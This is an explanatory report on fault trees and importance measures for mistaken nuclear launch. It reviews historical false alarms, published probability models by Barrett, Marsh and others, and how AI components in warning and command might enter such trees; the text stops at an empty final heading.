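# Fault-tree importance measures for AI in nuclear command and early warning

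## Fault trees and the path from a false alarm to a launch

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. Importance measures are numbers calculated from the tree that rank those failures by how much each one matters. Fault trees were first developed for nuclear missiles, and engineers now use both tools for nuclear power plants and aircraft. Both can also be applied to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. In an NC3 fault tree, the unwanted event is a launch by accident or on a false warning, and one of the smaller failures could be an error by an AI system. Nobody appears to have published importance measures for an AI component in such a tree.

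### Top events, basic events and gates

The top event of a fault tree is the outcome the analyst wants to prevent. The basic events at the bottom are failures or conditions that the analyst gives a probability and does not break down further. Gates join the levels. An OR gate passes a failure upward if at least one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate passes it only if all of them do. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for the company's aircraft engineers, recommends an OR gate if an event would cause the next one up by itself. Otherwise, it recommends identifying the necessary and sufficient events and joining them with an AND gate.

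Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, draw a tree for a fire-protection system. A cut-down version needs three basic events:

```
No water reaches the fire            (top event)
└─ OR
   ├─ Pump fails to start            (basic event)
   └─ Nothing detects the fire
      └─ AND
         ├─ Smoke detector fails     (basic event)
         └─ Heat detector fails      (basic event)
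```

Suppose each detector has a one-in-ten chance of failing and the pump has a one-in-fifty chance. The AND gate multiplies the detectors' probabilities: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The OR gate adds the pump's probability to that result, then subtracts the probability that both inputs fail, which the sum counts twice: 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.0002 = 0.0298. The pump is one-fifth as likely to fail as either detector, yet about two thirds of the total probability comes from the pump, because it has no backup. The pump alone and the two detectors together are the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. Multiplying the detectors' probabilities is valid only if they fail independently, so 0.01 is too low if both run off one power supply.

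A voting gate covers the cases in between by passing a failure upward when at least a set number of its inputs occur, such as two out of three. Designers like voting for sensors because a sensor can either miss a real event or raise a false alarm. Suppose each fire detector has a 10% chance of missing a fire and a 10% chance of a false alarm. If either of two detectors can start the sprinklers, the system misses 1% of fires but has a 19% chance of starting them when there is no fire. If both must agree, the figures swap. If any two of three must agree, both figures are 2.8%. Missile warning involves the same tradeoff, but waiting for confirmation also uses up time.

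### From missiles that launch themselves to leaders who are misled

Andrews and Lunt recount that Watson devised the fault tree at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1960s while working on the launch control system of the Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, adopted the idea from a Bell safety study of September 1962 and explained how the Minuteman contractors should apply it. The top event was "inadvertent launch", which in Boeing's worked example meant at least that the silo cover had come off and the first stage had ignited. Three branches led to this event. In the first, faults started the launch sequence at its beginning. In the second, faults put the system partway into the sequence when other faults had already completed the skipped steps. In the third, random failures produced the launch events with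 no sequence running. The analysis started from a system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", so it did not cover a president misreading a warning.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use "inadvertent" for almost the reverse of what Boeing feared. In their inadvertent war, the launch equipment works correctly, but leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and order what they take to be a counterattack. "Mistaken launch" is a clearer name for this. Boeing's concern was accidental or unauthorised launch, in which safeguards or procedures fail and a weapon is launched without an order from the leaders entitled to give one. Both differ from a deliberate first attack, which a state decides on with accurate information. These categories overlap a little, because brinkmanship deliberately raises the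 risk of the unintended kinds.

A fault tree for unintended launch has an OR gate directly under the top event, with mistaken launch as one input and accidental or unauthorised launch as the other. The tree excludes deliberate attack. An AI system that helps to interpret warning data belongs in the mistaken-launch branch, which follows a warning from sensor to leader.

### The warning chain

In June 1980 the chairman of the US Senate Armed Services Committee asked two colleagues to investigate a run of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described a system that detects missiles in two steps. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile itself minutes later. The military calls this pairing dual phenomenology. It is valuable because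 the two kinds of sensor respond to different physics. Sunlight that resembles a rocket plume in infrared leaves no radar track. In a fault tree, requiring both detections puts an AND gate in the path of a false alarm.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that the US system still raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. The Soviet Union wanted the same arrangement but never finished its radar network, so, as Podvig (1994) explains, it could not follow the rule strictly and relied more heavily on its satellites.

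After detection come people. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, and the other command posts assess an ambiguous signal in up to three conferences of rising seniority. Hart and Goldwater counted them:

| Conference | What prompts it | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | A detection or a change to the sensors that needs evaluating | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, plus 147 on possible threats to North America |
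| Threat Assessment | NORAD's commander sees a possible threat | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile Attack | The threat persists | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 |

No Missile Attack Conference had taken place by October 1980, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, knew of none in the United States since. The last step up, from a Threat Assessment Conference to a Missile Attack Conference, depends on how confident NORAD is. Barrett and colleagues model it as needing a high-confidence assessment, but in a White House notification table of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a medium assessment was enough to trigger it immediately.

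The four Threat Assessment Conferences had different causes. A radar misread a spent rocket body that was falling out of orbit. Someone fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computers. Soviet submarines fired four real missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading somewhere unusual. In June 1980 a faulty chip began putting 2s in place of zeros in the messages NORAD sent to other command posts. The chip was downstream of both the satellites and the radars, so requiring two sensors to agree could not block its error. Officers caught it because their direct feeds from the sensors were blank and the missile counts on different displays were inconsistent.

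A false alarm ends in a mistaken launch only if something produces a false indication, staff fail to explain it in time, they escalate it to the highest conference, and the leader then orders a launch. In a fault tree, this sequence is an AND gate with human judgement among its inputs. Boeing's guide has a variant for such steps, the INHIBIT gate, which passes an event upward only if a stated condition also holds. The analyst assigns a probability to that condition, which could be that the leader believes the warning.

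### Launch on warning, launch under attack and the minutes available

A state could wait for warheads to land before it responds, or it could launch while they are still in the air. The second policy has two versions. Under launch on warning, as Barrett and colleagues define it, evidence from either satellites or radar is enough for leaders to consider a launch order. Launch under attack requires evidence from both. This filters out more false alarms, but collecting the extra evidence reduces decision time, the minutes leaders have before an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated launch.

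An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Leaders get only part of that, and against a submarine close to the coast they may get nothing. Barrett and colleagues used the following ranges, which they took from an earlier model by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott and which rest on unclassified information:

| Apparent attack | Launch under attack: most likely minutes (range) | Launch on warning: most likely minutes (range) |
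|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) |

The short figures match officials' experience. When the radar misread the rocket body on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called William Odom, the national security adviser's military assistant, at four in the morning about a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he afterwards wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

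States keep their launch policies partly secret and partly bluff about them. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that US policy during the Cold War was to avoid relying irrevocably on launch on warning while leaving Soviet planners unsure. The physicist Richard Garwin thought having the option to launch on warning strengthened deterrence, but Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use launch under attack in calm periods and shift to launch on warning in a crisis.

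There is some evidence that NORAD's weighing of information shifted in this way. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic warning, which is intelligence that an attack may be coming. Positive signs from any two justified high confidence, which makes this a two-out-of-three voting gate. Once tension has made strategic warning positive, a false alarm from one sensor is enough to meet the threshold. If each sensor had a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm over some period (an invented figure), the chance of both erring together in calm times would be 1 in 10,000. In a crisis, when either is enough, the chance would be about 1 in 50, even though the hardware is as reliable as before. Blair also reported that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor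 as a sign of attack, which adds another way to meet the threshold.

An analyst can put the crisis into the tree as a house event, an input set to true or false to switch branches on or off, or can assign the crisis a probability. Either way, a reliability figure for a sensor, or for an AI system reading the sensor, means little without knowing whether it applies during a crisis or in normal conditions.

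### How far false alarms have travelled

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow where staff validated warnings from a satellite system that had entered service that year. Soviet radars alone gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. His displays reported one American missile launch, then another, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the US missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. Their best guess is that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors.

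Petrov judged that nobody starts a war with five missiles, and he reported that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks his report may have prevented a preliminary command that would have readied the chain for a launch order. He may not have been the only barrier, though. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered officers there calling him for more information.

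The alarm of 25 January 1995 went further, and it did not require a sensor to malfunction. A Norwegian and American team launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar tracked the rocket, but people and systems mistook it for a missile because its size, speed and trajectory were similar. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Accounts differ on what happened next. A history from EUCOM, the US military's European Command, describes Yeltsin deciding whether to launch on the United States and submarine commanders going to combat readiness. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which draws on several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, gives a calmer version in which Moscow quickly saw the error and stood down.

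Barrett and colleagues rate 1983 as roughly a Threat Assessment Conference that nobody promoted, and 1995 as roughly a Missile Attack Conference at which the leader chose not to launch. Which version is right affects their arithmetic, because 1995 is their only historical trial of a leader facing a serious false alarm, and the calmer version would make it a fairly easy trial.

In both cases, people interpreted the sensor data. An officer judged what the satellites had detected, and others worked out what the radar was tracking. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do some of this work by combining sensor data and suggesting courses of action, while humans keep the final decision. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an error in one such model could spread through the systems connected to it. If one part of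 this chain is an AI system, how much of the risk depends on it?

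## Published fault trees of mistaken nuclear launch

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) reviews the literature and lists only nine studies that model or estimate this probability, although it omits two relevant ones from the 1980s. The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues is the most useful of the nine for a fault-tree analyst because it has both a full tree and numbers to put into it. Barrett and colleagues set out the model in a June 2013 preprint and in a supplement to the published article.

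### The gates

The top event is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to mistaken signs of a nuclear attack by the other. Somewhat simplified, the tree looks like this:

```
Launch on mistaken signs of attack                 (top event)
└─ OR
   ├─ Launch in calm times
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Serious false alarm
   │     │  └─ OR
   │     │     ├─ Ordinary false alarm
   │     │     └─ Nuclear terrorism mistaken for an attack
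   │     ├─ Promotion to a Missile Attack Conference
   │     └─ Leader orders a launch
   └─ Launch in a crisis
      └─ AND
         ├─ US-Russian crisis under way
         ├─ Serious false alarm, or its equivalent
         │  └─ OR
         │     ├─ Ordinary false alarm
         │     ├─ Nuclear terrorism mistaken for an attack
         │     └─ Single-sensor alarm unresolved in time
         ├─ Promotion to a Missile Attack Conference
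         └─ Leader orders a launch
```

Ordinary false alarms are the kinds that have already happened, such as those caused by a faulty chip or a misread research rocket. They enter the tree as serious alarms, which are those that reach a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle of NORAD's three conference levels. Nuclear terrorism has its own small AND gate, which requires that terrorists carry out a nuclear attack on one of the two countries and that the attack resemble one by the other country.

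A low-level alarm, which prompts a Missile Display Conference, usually begins with a single sensor. In calm times, it does not escalate unless a second sensor confirms it. In a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a serious alarm if staff cannot explain it before the decision time runs out. They base this on Blair's account of how NORAD treated single sensors and sensor outages in a crisis. They class an unresolved alarm as a kind of sensor outage, partly because published figures suggest that the two are similar in frequency and duration.

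The last two conditions, promotion and the launch order, have separate probabilities for periods of calm and crisis because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe one has begun.

The arithmetic uses rates. Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as Poisson processes, which means that alarms arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. Rates add at an OR gate. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the alarm rate by the probability of each condition. If alarms of type *i* arrive at rate xᵢ and must meet conditions with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, the rate of the top event is

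x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

and the probability of at least one launch in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

In an example with invented round numbers, two serious alarms occur each year in calm times, officers promote one in fifty, and leaders launch in a third of those cases. The calm branch then contributes 2 × 1/50 × 1/3 = 0.0133 launches a year. If the crisis branch adds 0.005, the total rate is 0.0183 a year, and the chance of at least one launch in a year is 1.8%. At rates this low, the rate and the yearly probability are almost equal.

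A crisis needs slightly different treatment because it lasts for a while. The probability that one is under way at a given moment is the yearly chance that a crisis starts, multiplied by the fraction of a year it lasts.

### The inputs

Most inputs are ranges. The table combines values from the preprint with others that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, list.

| Input | Value | Basis |
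|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms a year in each country | 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 or 255, equally likely | NORAD's counts for 1977–83 |
| Serious alarms a year | 0 (probability 4/7) or 2 (probability 3/7) | The same seven years |
| Chance that a crisis starts in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One crisis in 50 years (Cuba), or three on a looser count |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis, measured by leaders' tension or by military alert |
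| Average time to resolve a low-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Models from the 1980s |
| Chance that the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles, not submarines | Anything from 0 to 100% | Both navies can patrol near the other's coast |
| Chance of a launch order at a Missile Attack Conference in calm times | 0 to 100%, averaging one in three | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
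| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging one in two | No cases |

For nuclear terrorism, Barrett and colleagues started from US senator Richard Lugar's survey of national security experts. The most common estimate was a 5% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and 79% of respondents expected terrorists to be responsible. Barrett and colleagues then multiplied these figures by three more probabilities: that the attack would be in the United States or Russia, that it would look like an attack by the other country, and that officers would promote the alarm. They let each of these three take any value from 0 to 1 and called the choice "somewhat arbitrary".

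The inputs at the top of the tree have the least data behind them. NORAD recorded hundreds of low-level alarms, but any estimate of the chance that a leader would launch is based on one event or none. Barrett and colleagues ran the tree 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges of possible values each time, so their result is a range of probabilities.

### Results and what they imply about importance

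Barrett and colleagues calculated each result twice, once for a base case in which leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, and once for an alternative in which leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis.

| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
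| Median if one country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The mean is well above the median because a minority of draws give very high probabilities. The top of the base-case interval is 350 times the bottom. The historical record narrows that interval very little, because 37 years without a mistaken launch are strong evidence only against an average above about 8% a year.

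The comparisons in the table work much like importance measures. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the top event's probability falls if a given event cannot occur. Ruling out launches in calm times halves the mean risk, so these launches have a risk reduction worth of about 2, or about 3 using the median. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing a given event. It is about 0.5 for the crisis condition, because the other half of the mean risk comes from launches during crises.

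A crisis has a 2% chance of occurring each year and lasts about three weeks, so one is under way roughly 0.1% of the time. For crises to account for half the risk, an average day of crisis must be several hundred times as dangerous as an average calm day. Single-sensor alarms explain much of the difference. At the average rate in NORAD's seven yearly counts, a three-week crisis would contain about eight low-level alarms in each country but only about 0.05 serious ones. During a crisis, any of those eight could lead to a launch if staff ran out of time to explain it.

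Moving submarines away changes this input. It leaves the number of alarms unchanged but gives staff longer to explain each one, because a missile fired from farther away takes longer to arrive. If both countries did it, the base-case median would fall by two thirds. That is more than the crisis share of the mean, even though decision time matters only in the crisis branch. This is probably because medians, unlike means, do not add up across branches. In more than half of the draws, the rate of serious alarms is zero, and most of the risk in those draws comes from crises.

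Barrett and colleagues assume that a country at lowered alert would not launch on a false alarm, so every path to the top event requires a country to be on alert. If both countries spend half their time at lowered alert, the risk roughly halves.

Nuclear terrorism contributes little. In the base case, it causes false alarms at the level of a Missile Attack Conference at a median rate of 0.0006 a year, compared with 0.01 for ordinary causes. If only alarms during a crisis are counted, the rates are 0.0000008 and 0.003. The rate for terrorism falls much further because an attack would have to coincide with a crisis by chance. This is one of the less secure findings because, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, terrorists could choose to strike during a crisis or cause one.

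Using better sensors to cut the rate of ordinary false alarms lowers the estimated risk less than proportionally. Barrett and colleagues infer the chance of promotion from the number of serious alarms that officers have not promoted. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers reliably stop them, so the estimated chance of promotion rises. This rise comes from the estimation method and does not show that officers become more credulous when sensors produce fewer false alarms.

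### How serious were the serious alarms?

The 1980s models used much of the same NORAD data but gave very different results. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared the two launch policies in peacetime. Under launch on warning, one false alarm is enough to start a war. Marsh counted six serious alarms in six years, so the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year. She called this a lower bound because an alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president to act on weak evidence.

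A mistaken launch under attack requires false alarms from two kinds of sensor that overlap for at least three minutes, Marsh's minimum time for carrying out a launch order. For an apparent attack by land-based missiles, the second alarm must start within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait is at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years.

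An AND gate accounts for almost all of the difference between a wait of one year and one of 19,467 years, but it has this large an effect only if the sensors fail independently. The faulty chip of 1980 bypassed the gate. Marsh noted that sabotage and the spread of nuclear weapons would shorten the wait, but her calculation has no term for errors like the chip's.

Her thesis also raises a problem for the 2013 tree. Barrett and colleagues describe a serious alarm as one that a second sensor has usually confirmed. According to Marsh, the sensor sites confirmed none of the six alarms. If she is right, the six were weaker evidence of an attack than the tree implies, and officers would have found them easier to dismiss than an alarm that a second sensor had confirmed. The historical record would then be weak evidence of how they would handle a convincing alarm.

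Two serious alarms occurred in each of 1978, 1979 and 1980, and none in the next three years. Marsh reports that NORAD had changed its procedure by the time she wrote and would probably halt the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. Low-level alarms rose every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which she attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Barrett and colleagues draw from the seven years as if the differences between them were due to chance, and apply the result to the decades that followed. They had no newer counts to use because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

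Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) focused on crises in *Accidental Nuclear War* and found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. Under that policy, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Multiplying this by a 2% yearly chance of a crisis gives roughly a 1% yearly chance of such an alarm, without accounting for the possibility that a leader declines to launch. This is close to the 1% mean in the crisis-only column above, but the two models share data and assumptions about timing, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

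Marsh had objected to an earlier version of this work by Sennott and Crissey. She wrote that they counted every Missile Display Conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation was automatic once an alarm outlasted the time to decide. The 2013 tree addresses her second objection by adding promotion and a launch decision. Her first objection still partly applies because low-level alarms drive the tree's crisis branch.

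### Two other challenges to the numbers

Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures resemble NORAD's. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a different system, in which the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory even after Soviet leaders had sent the preliminary command that readied the chain. In a fault tree, this adds a condition under the Russian AND gate that no ordinary false alarm can meet. A terrorist nuclear bomb could meet it, so the Russian risk would be smaller and terrorism would account for a larger share of it. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable warning data alone. Podvig thinks this may be partly a bluff and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

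He also doubts that the Norwegian rocket of 1995 led anyone to activate the leaders' nuclear briefcases. If he is right, the risk estimated by the 2013 model would rise, because the incident would no longer be evidence that a leader can decline to launch. The average chance of a launch order in calm times would go from one in three to one in two.

The crisis rate has a thin basis too. It comes from Martin Hellman, an engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, who modelled a war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. Baum and colleagues summarise his 2008 model as a chain of four steps:

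- an initiating event, 0.06 a year
- growth into a full crisis, probability 0.33
- first use of a nuclear weapon, probability 0.1 to 0.5
- escalation to full-scale war, probability 0.1 to 0.5

The first two steps give the 2% yearly chance of a crisis, and all four give a 0.02% to 0.5% yearly chance of full-scale war by this route. Hellman based the numbers for the first two steps on three possible initiating events, one of which became a crisis. Baum and colleagues point out that slightly different luck could have produced one or five initiating events instead of three.

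Hellman estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that nuclear deterrence fails at a rate on the order of 1% a year. Barrett and colleagues observe that this is about equal to their median. The match is less reassuring than it sounds, because his figure covers every way a nuclear war could start and theirs covers only mistaken launch. The two agree only if mistaken launch accounts for most of the risk. The estimates are also not independent, since Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

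Hellman acknowledges the method's limits. A cooling pump either works or has failed, but crises vary in severity, and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous. The 2013 tree has only two settings, calm and crisis. He still thinks an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude is useful, because it can distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 1 in 100 million. He also agrees that risk is concentrated in time, with the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounting for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955.

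### Trees that cover more routes

Later fault trees are broader and do not include probabilities. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's 2016 paper for the RAND Corporation, contains three such trees.

The first tree closely follows the 2013 model but omits nuclear terrorism and treats conventional war like a crisis. It also requires only a *perceived* crisis. In 1983, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear strike, while NATO saw no crisis. Because of one-sided scares like this, counting only shared crises would underestimate how often the crisis condition is true.

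RAND's second tree covers a conventional war near Russia's borders. The United States crosses a Russian nuclear threshold, either because its leaders misjudge where the threshold is or because its forces make a mistake. Russia responds with a tactical nuclear weapon, and the war then escalates to a strategic launch. Nobody has to believe a false alarm for this to happen, so most of the sequence falls outside mistaken launch as defined here.

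The last of the three concerns Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. A mistaken launch by this route needs all of the following:

- Perimeter exists in working order, and Russia has activated it in a perceived crisis.
- Something that resembles a nuclear explosion occurs near Moscow, such as a meteoroid or a terrorist bomb.
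- Communications with the leadership fail at about the same time.
- The operator in the bunker lets the launch go ahead.

The inputs to the AND gate may not be independent, which would make it weaker than it looks. In one of Barrett's scenarios, a single terrorist bomb both trips the explosion sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, leaving the operator with little other information. Podvig reports that Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic version, but it lacked support among the leadership and never operated.

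The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues is broader still. It covers all nuclear-armed states and has 14 scenarios in two groups. In six, a state knowingly launches a nuclear first strike after a crisis or conventional war escalates. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that it is retaliating. Four of these begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack. The remaining four begin with a false alarm, which can come from a military exercise, a nonmilitary event such as a research rocket, human error or a technology glitch.

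Baum and colleagues matched 60 historical incidents to these scenarios but gave no probability. They wrote that any figure would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. One obstacle is that an analyst needs to know how close each incident came to war, not just how many there were, and historians disagree about that closeness. Some argue that many incidents came very close, while others think none since 1945 has.

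### What the trees leave out

None of these trees has accidental or unauthorised launch as its top event. The 2018 model includes unauthorised and accidental explosions, but only as events that another state might mistake for an attack. The 1980s models, the 2013 tree and the RAND trees also cover only the United States and Russia or the Soviet Union. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are shorter, and the two countries have fought each other repeatedly, so numbers from NORAD's records are a poor guide to them.

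None of the trees contains an AI component, and there is no single obvious place to add one. In the 2018 model, an AI system's report of missiles when nothing was there would count as a technology glitch, but mistaking a real research rocket for a missile would fall under nonmilitary events. In the 2013 tree, an AI system that screened sensor data could change the number of alarms and the time staff need to resolve them. If it also advised commanders, it could change the chances of promotion and launch. Barrett and colleagues treat nearly all of these inputs as uncorrelated, which is hard to defend if the same AI system affects several of them.

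## What AI does in nuclear warning and command, and how it fails

An AI component's place in a launch tree depends on its job. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review gave NC3: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and managing the forces. US officials have described some use for AI in most of them.

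Whether nuclear warning and command already use AI depends partly on how AI is defined. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count software that follows fixed rules as AI. By that definition, AI is already part of missile warning, where programs identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data and pass the result to human operators to validate. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He presumably meant newer systems that learn from data. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with General Anthony Cotton's testimony six months earlier. Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, saw opportunities to move toward "adopting AI/ML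 into the nuclear systems architecture".

The difference between fixed-rule software and learned models matters for a fault tree. Fixed-rule software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can check it against its rules. A learned model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and there have been few real attacks or serious false alarms to train it on.

### Uses, tests and proposals

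The newer work in sensor processing is still in development. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Agahi also discusses two possible uses: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and looking for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor.

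NORAD's Pathfinder system merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to stay in separate systems, according to Mishra and Reiner, who describe it as part of early warning. However, NORAD also watches for aircraft, and TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) mentions that the military already uses AI in domestic airspace. Pathfinder is therefore weak evidence that a learned model assesses missile attacks.

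*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) with a deadline of 24 September 2026, seeks software to combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports on space and missile threats. The software must display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and ideally within two. It would send them both to human operators and directly to automated command-and-control software. DIU does not describe the software as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but missile warning would be an obvious use for it.

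Intelligence analysis is the best-confirmed use of modern AI, although it mostly happens outside NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its recent operations in Iran. Mishra and Reiner write that analysts use image recognition to monitor mobile launchers and nuclear submarines. They also write that language software can scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension, and often does similar work already, but they name no system that does this.

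STRATCOM's decision-support tools are in development. TWZ quotes Cotton announcing them in October 2024. A month later he said that, for example, when a president asks how to carry out a course of action, he wanted STRATCOM to be able to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

AI for launch communications is still an idea. Major General Ty Neuman, who directed planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, suggested in March 2025 that AI could choose the fastest and most secure path for an order to reach the forces that would carry it out. On the same panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using AI to predict when NC3 equipment will need maintenance. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force was seeking one AI interface to about 60 disconnected data systems for the Minuteman III missile, which may have to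 stay in service until it is 66 or even 80 years old.

The Pentagon does not seem to treat AI in nuclear operations as urgent. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that it was "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses of AI, though work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity.

### Russia, China and automated retaliation

There is much less public evidence about Russia and China. Shanahan's statement that no nuclear state appears to intend direct integration covers both countries, but a lack of evidence means less when governments publish so little. He also thinks the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even more blurred in some other nuclear states than in the United States. If so, AI in a conventional system could more easily influence nuclear decisions in those states.

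Russia's Perimeter is an automated retaliation system, but it does not need AI. Barrett lists three conditions that come before the bunker officer's decision, and fixed rules are enough to check that the system has been activated, that there are signs of a nuclear explosion, and that contact with the leadership has been lost. If Russia used a learned model to interpret the explosion sensors, the model's errors would affect one input of Perimeter's AND gate. Replacing the officer with AI would be a bigger change because it would remove the only human judgement at the end of the sequence.

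### What the promises of human control cover

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Congress stated in Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. As Hays quotes it, the section lists three areas of concern: how weapons systems function, how crews validate communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

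These promises cover only parts of the launch tree. The US-China agreement covers the leader's launch order, which is one input to the AND gate for mistaken launch. The three areas in Section 1638 mainly concern accidental or unauthorised launch. Neither promise would be broken if an AI system's output convinced a human president that an attack was under way.

STRATCOM has promised more. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, and "informing" would cover warning. France, the United Kingdom and the United States used similar words in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations that did not mention AI. According to Shanahan, the State Department's draft declaration on military AI contained the same commitment, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

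A human in the loop blocks an error only if they can detect it. Neuman told the 2025 panel that people must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupted data makes its output impossible to trust. An officer who sees the AI's conclusion without the underlying sensor data has little to check it against.

### From functions to basic events

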